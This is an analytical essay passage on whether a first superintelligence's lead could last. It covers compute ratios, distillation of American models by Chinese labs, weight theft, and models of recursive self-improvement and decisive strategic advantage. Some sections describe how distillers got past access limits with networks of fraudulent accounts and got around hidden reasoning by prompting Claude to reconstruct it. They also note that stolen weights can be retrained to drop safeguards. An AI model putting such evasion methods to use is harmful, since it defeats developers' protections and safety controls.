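*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about sixfold each year. Suppose a follower has 1/R of the leader's compute and gets the same algorithms at the same time. It can match the leader's present model once algorithms are R times as efficient, which takes ln R / ln 6 years. For R = 9, that is 2.20 / 1.79, or about 1.2 years. The table gives other cases, with a slower rate of progress for comparison.

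| Follower's compute relative to the leader's | Lag if efficiency improves sixfold a year | Lag if it improves threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3.5 (one Chinese lab against one American lab) | 8 months | 14 months |
| 1/5.3 (the Federal Reserve's national ratio) | 11 months | 18 months |
| 1/9 (Parrack's national ratio) | 15 months | 2 years |
| 1/100 | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 1/1,000 | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |

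A given chip shortage causes a shorter delay when the field moves faster. This is the main reason a ninefold advantage in chips has come with a lead of only months. Comparing single labs gives a lead of eight months, close to the measured gap, but the agreement is partly luck because the calculation leaves out the follower's new chips. If the follower's compute also tripled each year, the eight-month estimate would fall to five months and the 15-month estimate to nine.

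The small projects in the table matter as much as China does to how long a first superintelligence would stay the only one. If sixfold gains continued and the algorithms spread, a project with a thousandth of the leader's compute could train an equivalent of the first superintelligence about four years later. That delay would be shorter if the project had more chips and longer if the leader kept its algorithms secret.

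This calculation assumes that the follower gets every algorithm as soon as the leader does, which can't be quite true. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since labs find better algorithms by running experiments. A Chinese lab that did research 1.9 times more slowly and had to find everything itself would fall almost six months further behind the leader each year, or about 17 months over three years. The measured lag has barely grown, which is hard to explain unless a good part of the progress in Chinese models came from American ones.

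## Distillation, published research and theft as ways to copy AI models

Every answer an AI company sells is also a potential training example for a competitor's model. Someone who asks a strong model to repair a program gets the repaired program and usually an explanation. A rival can collect many thousands of such exchanges and train its own model to answer the same way. Export controls on chips don't prevent this, because the chips that produce the answers are in American data centers.

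CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists three ways Chinese developers try to get around their shortage of compute: distillation, industrial espionage and finding more chips. American ideas also reach China through published papers, downloadable models and researchers who change jobs.

### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picking one. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation as training a "student" model to match all the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" computes. If the teacher gives token x the probability p(x) and the student gives it q(x), training adjusts the student to minimize −Σ p(x) log q(x), which is smallest when the two models' probabilities are identical. The probabilities give the student more information than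 the chosen token alone, because they also show which other tokens were likely.

Customers of a commercial model normally see only the text it produces, so a competitor distilling it collects that text and trains its own model to predict it. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert prefers to call this synthetic data, and considers it arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones.

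Distillation is cheap because the student's developer pays for the teacher's answers but not for the research behind them. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and a company that buys good answers can skip some of those experiments. It also uses the leader's chips, since the teacher runs on them. Lambert thinks it is far easier to get access to a forbidden American model than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips and set them up.

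Distillation needs only a modest amount of text. According to a Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at $10 per million tokens.

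DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Size is the number of parameters a model uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters used (billions) | Mathematics contest (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | PhD-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
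| Distilled Qwen | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

A student model one twenty-fifth the size of its teacher keeps most of the teacher's ability in easier mathematics but scores almost two thirds lower on a harder contest. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model one hundredth the size of its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

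Distillation also can't replace the reinforcement learning that produces the best reasoning models, because the student has to generate its own attempts during that training. Lambert points out that generating them takes most of the compute. A distilled model does start this training in a better position.

A distilled model can sometimes outperform the model it learned from. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Opus, largely thanks to good distillation inside the company. In April 2026 the White House said that models distilled without permission don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. CAISI found Z.ai's next model four months behind the American frontier at hacking.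 Lebovic and CAISI could both be right, because a distilled model can overtake the older model it learned from and still trail the newest one.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had tricked OpenAI's models into outputting their reasoning, which the company hides from customers. According to Just Security, OpenAI later told the House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access limits to collect outputs.

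In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced chains of thought to train on. Others had Claude grade answers so that its grades could be used in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

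Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it had reasons to make the accusation, but its evidence is specific. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Lambert, who was not involved, estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together taken 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought that was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3, an American open model he worked on, had used 20 billion tokens of comparable data. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 percent of those Anthropic counted, to have a negligible effect.

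In April, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract abilities from American models. The next day, the White House published a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The memo alleged campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

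On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. They said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

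The advisory has at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake casts little doubt on whether distillation happened, but the advisory doesn't give enough evidence for the stronger claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development.

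Reuters provided some independent evidence. In August, AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reported Reuters' review of more than 80 papers and patents, in which military researchers described training on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Reuters' November investigation covered more than 300 documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data. Much of this work aimed to produce small models cheap enough for factories, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese companies reach the frontier.

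China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless. In July, at talks with American officials in Chengdu, Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, an American official told Reuters. A US official quoted by AsiaOne said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

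### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

The main rival explanation is that Chinese companies get more out of each chip (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). A language model works out how each token relates to all the others, a step called attention, and in the basic version doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, said Chinese labs had found algorithms that simplify this calculation by a factor of about ten. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures businesses' use of AI, found that Chinese models handled about 75 percent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones.

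These savings are probably real, but they explain less of the gap's size than they seem to. Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so American labs can use them too, and a method both sides use doesn't change the ratio between them. Epoch AI also doubts that labs with little compute innovate faster, since the labs with the most compute produced the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and reasoning models. Lambert thinks Chinese labs are probably slightly more efficient, because they have to be.

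Distillation helps the follower much more than the leader, so it can narrow the ratio. Epoch AI cautiously guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs several times over, though probably not tenfold. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, cutting compute by a factor of S equals ln S / ln 6 years of algorithmic progress, which is about five months for a twofold cut, seven for a threefold cut and eleven for a fivefold cut. Chinese models now lag by about half a year, so they would be 11 to 17 months behind if they had never had American outputs to learn from.

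That range is probably too high. If Chinese companies could no longer distill American models, they could use their own best models to generate training data, though this would take chips they need for other things. Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to what Chinese labs can do, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among several pressures that together might widen the gap to nine months, only about three months more than in October.

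In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the sources of Chinese AI capability into homegrown and US-derived. The homegrown sources are China's own compute, talent and data. The US-derived sources are smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers who return to China, Chinese developers' use of American models in their own work, and the reinforcement-learning environments that Chinese companies buy, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. Tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because its effect may be large and it is comparatively easy to fix.

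In Gan's model, 81 percent of the follower's progress came from the leader. That figure would cover all these sources together, and it depends on the forecasters' judgment that China would need a year to catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy, in which smuggled chips and stolen advances hold the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. Chinese models have trailed by less than that on Epoch AI's index, seven months on average, but the strategy assumes a decade in which China makes far fewer chips than the United States.

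The division matters because a US cutoff would end some US-derived sources sooner than others. Smuggled chips keep working for years. A distilled model keeps its abilities, but the follower learns less and less from a teacher model it has already queried millions of times. Help with everyday programming could end the day an American company closed the follower's accounts. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool to write its own software.

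### Papers, open models and people

Google researchers invented the transformer and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). DeepSeek built some of its distilled R1 models on Meta's open Llama models, and after R1 came out, Meta reportedly assembled teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques. A follower doesn't always need a full description of a system to copy it. According to Epoch AI, academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

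SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the same cycle in early language models, reasoning models and later models that work as agents. One lab makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. If this is right, the time others take to catch up after each advance measures the lead better than the gap on any one day.

Open models spread capability faster than papers do, because anyone with enough hardware can run them immediately, and the company that released them can't take them back. Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers have also begun building products on Chinese open models.

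Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, as Samuel Slater did. Epoch AI thinks this movement favors the richest labs on balance. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But hiring new researchers doesn't stop a rival from using ideas it learned from the leader's former staff, so even a few departures can give a rival the leader's methods.

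AI differs most from the stealth fighter in how it can be copied. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but argue that AI advances, unlike manufacturing skill, spread through papers, paid access to models and the hiring of researchers. They may underrate the unwritten skill that a large training run requires, but Chinese labs have already shown that they can carry out such runs.

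### Stolen weights and secrets

A rival with enough chips can run a stolen model immediately, but the copy won't improve unless someone develops it further. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, such a theft is a turning point in the race.

The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In May 2026 Arbel and Tokson judged that security at American AI companies was often too weak to keep out sophisticated government hackers, which would put those companies below RAND's top two levels. They mention at least one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company, and others may have gone unnoticed.

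Nobody has shown that China has stolen a frontier model's weights. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* says there is no way to determine whether DeepSeek stole any, but that theft is unlikely because the expected secondary signs are missing. It adds that weight files are massive and that probably only the victim would notice a theft.

Model files are large, so a company can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, a fiftieth of the data Chinese hackers took from American defense programs. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. If the company limited traffic leaving the machines that store the model to one megabit per second, the copy would take three months. The limit would do little against distillation, since 4 billion tokens of text come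 to only about 16 gigabytes, and it wouldn't stop an employee from sharing a training method from memory.

A copied model may also be less safe than the original, and a copy of an aligned superintelligence would not necessarily be aligned. Anthropic warns that companies that distill its models are unlikely to keep the safeguards against uses such as developing bioweapons. Someone who stole the weights could retrain the model to drop its restrictions or serve other goals.

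### Defenses and their cost

OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its models since o1, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, which Lambert thinks was probably out of fear of distillation. Hiding the reasoning prevents customers from checking how the model reached its answer and deprives academics of material they had been building on. DeepSeek's prompts to Claude suggest that copiers can get around this defense by asking the model to reconstruct its reasoning. The reconstruction may not match what the model did, but it can still be a good training example.

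Limits on access have worked poorly. Anthropic found one proxy service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers, and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. Anthropic then built detectors for suspicious patterns and tightened checks on students, security researchers and startups, who had the easiest routes to an account. These checks also burden honest members of those groups.

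NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This works only if the company can identify the distillers, because otherwise paying customers get worse answers. The agencies also report that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures. Lambert thinks completely preventing distillation is close to impossible, and that restricting chip sales would do far more.

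The surest defense against distillation is to restrict access to the model. A company can keep its best system for its own use, offer it only to selected customers, or put it only inside its own products. Lambert expects no leading lab to stop selling direct access soon, because those sales are too central to its business. Distillation makes it harder to decide whether to sell access, since it lets followers offer similar abilities without paying for the research. Just Security argues that this weakens the economic basis of American leadership in AI.

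### What an aligned superintelligence would give away

The first company with an aligned superintelligence would face the same choice with far more at stake. How much it revealed about its AI would depend on what it sold. A chemist could work out a new drug's formula by analyzing it, but would learn very little about the AI that designed it. A mathematical proof would be more useful to a follower, which could check the reasoning and train a model on it. Letting customers ask the AI whatever they like would reveal the most, because a follower could choose the questions and send as many as it needed.

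The amount of text a follower needs would be hard to notice among ordinary customers' usage. If a hundred million people each received 1,000 tokens a day, the superintelligence would produce 100 billion tokens daily. Four billion tokens, 4 percent of that daily output, were enough to distill R1. A superintelligence would surely take more text to imitate, but even a hundred times as much would equal only four days' output.

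A product can show rivals that a working method exists even if it reveals nothing about that method, as o1 did for reasoning models. If one company suddenly produced cures for several major diseases, other governments would conclude that it had superintelligence, and might speed up their own AI projects as Stalin sped up the Soviet atomic bomb project after Hiroshima.

Some writers conclude from this that no lead in AI can last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI capabilities spread like other software and that advantages disappear within months. His main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, but a percentage gap is a poor measure of how many months one side is behind. Asia Society puts the gap at two or three months in 2026, down from 12–14 months, which is less than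 CAISI or Epoch AI found. The argument is strongest for a leader that sells access to its best model, and weaker for one that keeps the model secret, as OpenAI did for months before it released o1.

Secrecy would be an odd policy for an aligned superintelligence, though, because much of its value would lie in helping people. Curing diseases openly would attract attention, but people would die if it withheld cures to avoid that. The leader might compromise by using its AI privately and selling only the results, such as drugs, materials and security fixes. It would still give up much of its potential revenue, and so could buy fewer of the chips that would keep it ahead.

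Copying a superintelligence would also take large resources. If a student model can't be a hundred times smaller than its teacher model, small projects couldn't distill the first superintelligence until computing became much cheaper. The first copies would come from large companies or states that already had enough chips for a model of similar size and for their own reinforcement learning.

Distillation also takes time. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run takes once a follower knows exactly what to do. The American frontier now advances about 3.5 points on the Epoch index in that time, so a distilled model is somewhat out of date when it is released. A superintelligence that did its own research might improve far more in three months, and a follower would then be copying a system the leader had already replaced.

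## Whether recursive self-improvement widens a lead

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

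Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think a first superintelligence's lead could be permanent. Rivals need months or years to gain from distillation, theft or independent discovery, and a leader could stay ahead if its AI improved itself faster than they caught up.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI does the research that produces better AI, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow, so even a small lead becomes one that nobody can close. They found versions of it among people who build AI. In a pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The prediction concerns later models, so it is too early to check, but there was no sign of it coming true in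 October 2026, when the best Chinese model trailed the American frontier by about half a year, as usual.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. No chain reaction could sustain itself until each neutron produced, on average, at least one new neutron. When the average exceeded one by 0.06 percent, the reaction doubled every two minutes. AI might likewise improve steadily for years while people do the research, then improve much faster once each improvement the AI makes leads to more than one further improvement.

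Hanson thought the history of economic growth was a better guide. Growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, but the first village and the first factory did not take over the world. Useful innovations were numerous, mostly small, and easy for others to adopt. He also thought a capable mind consists mostly of a large stock of knowledge, which a small project could not produce alone.

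Language models have so far mostly fit Hanson's view, since they learned from text that billions of people wrote and several companies built them at about the same time. Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google DeepMind announced in 2017. It started with random moves, and after three days of playing against itself it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But research doesn't have fixed rules and a clear winner, as Go does.

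Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would speed up AI research, but that many projects would have AIs fairly good at improving AI before any project had one that was extremely good at it. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. People call this a slow takeoff, although it would be faster than any growth in history. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reviews a similar forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson. He expected about three years to pass between AI that can do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. A leader six months ahead would have the most advanced AI to itself for part of that time, but its rivals would already have capable AIs of their own.

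### When each improvement pays for the next

Economists have turned Yudkowsky's chain reaction into a model of research. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more researchers, or of better ones, and those researchers produce better software. Working against this, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the standard version as

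dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of AI technology, R is research output and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1, and it is lower the more that researchers working in parallel duplicate each other. β is greater than 0, and it is higher the faster ideas get harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and its output grows in proportion to software quality, A. A then grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is the return to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far, after allowing for duplication, doubles once. The growth rate rises over time if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

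The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes six months and no effort is duplicated (λ = 1). Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Return r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 12 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 1.9 | 6 months | 1.6 months | under 10 days |

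Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate the returns to research in three fields of AI, and their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculates the effect of returns of that size. If AI did all the research and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

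Tadepalli thinks the standard model treats researchers as too interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore splits progress into capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (the work it gets from each chip on those tasks). Both have to improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more and more tasks.

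From recent data, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Efficiency is probably the limiting factor, and its central estimate is barely above the threshold. When he ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges, 49 percent of the runs ended in an explosion. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress did, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 percent mostly reflects uncertainty about the inputs.

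With a return below 1, the leader would still benefit from its AI. Tadepalli asks whether progress would keep accelerating with no new chips or staff, but AI companies are adding both. AI could double or triple the speed of a leader's research for years without setting off an explosion.

### Whether chips limit the loop

AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. If testing is the slow step, a million extra AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

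Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the question in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labor can replace the compute used for experiments. Suppose labor and compute matter equally, and L and K are their amounts relative to today. If σ = 1, research output is √(L × K), so a hundred times as much labor with the same compute gives ten times the output. If σ = 0.5, output is 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K), so a hundred times the labor gives 1.98 times the output, and no amount of labor can double it. With σ below 1, software alone could set off an explosion only if progress made further progress so much easier that human researchers could have set one off without AI.

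Nobody has a firm estimate of σ. According to Chan and colleagues, the little data that exists rules out an explosion from software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can sometimes predict from tiny models what will work in large ones, and AI might get better at such predictions. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of past software progress may come from a few methods that help much more at large scale than at small scale. A project without enough chips for large experiments would have trouble finding such methods.

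Chan and colleagues list other possible limits. A big training run can take three months or more, even with very capable designers, though a company can keep improving an existing model in the meantime. Internet text is running short, so further gains depend on data that models generate and check themselves. That works well in programming and mathematics, and it should work for AI research too, because an AI can quickly test a change to a training method. Biology often requires slow laboratory experiments. A leader could therefore pull far ahead in AI research before it does so in medicine or weapons.

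Whether chips limit AI research also matters for later projects. If they do, a runaway lead is less likely, but a small project is also less likely to repeat what the leader did. If thinking can replace experiments, the leader might pull far ahead with the chips it has, and a later project with far fewer chips could do the same. A chip bottleneck would therefore tend to keep the projects in the same order and the gaps between them small. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to weak evidence, most of which comes from fitting models like these to a few years of history.

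### What faster growth does to a six-month lag

Suppose a follower goes through exactly the same stages as the leader, six months later. The leader is then 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year (2^0.5), and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month (2^6). Bostrom's frontrunner argument relies on faster growth widening the capability gap in this way, even when the time lag stays the same.

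A fixed set of chips can do only so much useful work, though, however good the software. Software improvement therefore eventually reaches a ceiling, and a follower that keeps going reaches the same one. The next table shows this for a return of 1.9 and a first doubling that takes six months. The ceiling of ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, is arbitrary.

| Months since the leader's takeoff began | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
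|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 times |
| 12 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.8 times |
| 18 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 8 times |
| 20.6 | 10 (ceiling) | 3.5 | 91 times |
| 24 | 10 | 5.6 | 21 times |
| 26.6 | 10 | 10 (ceiling) | equal |

For the first year and a half, the leader is less than ten times as capable as the follower. The ratio then rises to 91 in under three months, and six months later it is back to 1. The leader is more than ten times as capable for only about six and a half months. To make its lead last, it has to use that time to gain an advantage that will remain once the follower's software is just as good, such as by getting more chips or stopping the follower. Otherwise, only its hardware advantage will remain. A follower with a ninth of the chips could run equally good AI, but only a ninth as many copies.

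The real ceiling could be much lower or higher than a thousandfold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* forecasts that software alone will deliver the equivalent of more than three years of total AI progress at recent rates. It places this forecast between the views of those who doubt that an explosion will happen and those who expect extremely rapid and lasting growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks that after a rapid explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. If he is right, six months at the ceiling might be enough for a leader willing to use them.

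The calculation also assumes that the follower does its research as fast as the leader did. The follower would be slower if it had fewer chips and faster if it copied the leader's work, and it could skip much of the research if it stole a model already at the ceiling.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

The leader's advantage is easiest to see in a fast takeoff. In a 2019 essay republished by AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff could also give a single project a decisive strategic advantage, and put the chance at 30 percent or more. He started from Christiano's prediction of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster."

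Kokotajlo first claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology advances ten to a hundred times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should be worth as much as thirty years were then.

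He then argued that one project could keep such a lead. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so they would not speed up as much as research. Britain failed to keep its machines at home, but a whole economy leaks more than one company does. The company could also go several years without selling its best work, as Google's DeepMind had already done, by living on money from its investors or parent company.

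Christiano objected that selling technology funds more research, so in a fast-growing economy a project that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with projects that did. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the growing economy and spend the money on a secret project. Christiano had already agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and doubted only that a much smaller organization could.

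A few months after writing the essay, Kokotajlo realized that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). Suppose each project finds 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If every project speeds up tenfold, those 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

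Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the first car is still three seconds ahead at the top. Likewise, the leading project's lead in time would stay the same if each project kept all its ideas secret. In practice, projects share many ideas. If the leader makes 10 percent of its progress itself and gets the other 90 percent from public research, most of its acceleration comes from work that speeds up both projects equally, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

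Kokotajlo concluded that an automatic force works against any one project becoming dominant, and that this force is stronger when research is spread more widely. He still believed that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs to dominate, and that leads of a few months to three years are fairly common. He also thought that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to become dominant.

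This correction damages the 2019 argument, but how far it applies to AI in 2026 depends on where each project's progress comes from. The leading American companies keep many of their methods secret, so less of the leader's progress may come from public research than Kokotajlo assumed. A follower, however, gets much of its progress from the answers the leader's models give, the leader's papers and its former staff. The lead in time can then hold steady even while research speeds up, provided the leader stops its own work from reaching the follower.

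### Building the next model with the leader's latest one

The economist Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of compute bottlenecks, objected to the idea that self-improvement preserves a lead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower could then buy access to GPT-8 and use it to build GPT-9, taking the lead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Distillation copies a model's abilities, but here the follower would use the model as a research team, so the result could be better than the original.

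The surest defense against distillation would also keep rivals from using GPT-8 for their own AI research. The leader could keep GPT-8 inside the company and sell a weaker model, or one that is excellent at a single kind of work but no good at AI research. A ban on using the model to build competitors would be harder to enforce, because a request to speed up a training program looks like ordinary programming.

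If the leader did sell access, it could still limit how much any customer used. AI research done by AI takes enormous numbers of chips. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their own models as an ordinary customer does. A follower that could buy access equivalent to a few thousand AI programmers would get some help, but it could not match the scale of the leader's research. Buying enough to match it would also be conspicuous, and the revenue would fund the leader's next data center.

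Stolen weights would get around both limits. The objection doesn't prove that a lead can't last, but it does show that the growth model applies to a single project only while it keeps its best AI to itself. If the project sells that AI to everyone, everyone's research speeds up together, and the leader's remaining advantages are its chips and whatever it hasn't released.

American companies have used new models themselves for weeks or months before selling them widely, so each model speeds up the leader's research first and then the follower's.

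### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

Until late 2026, most claims about recursive self-improvement came from the companies' own reports. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the models improve as a result.

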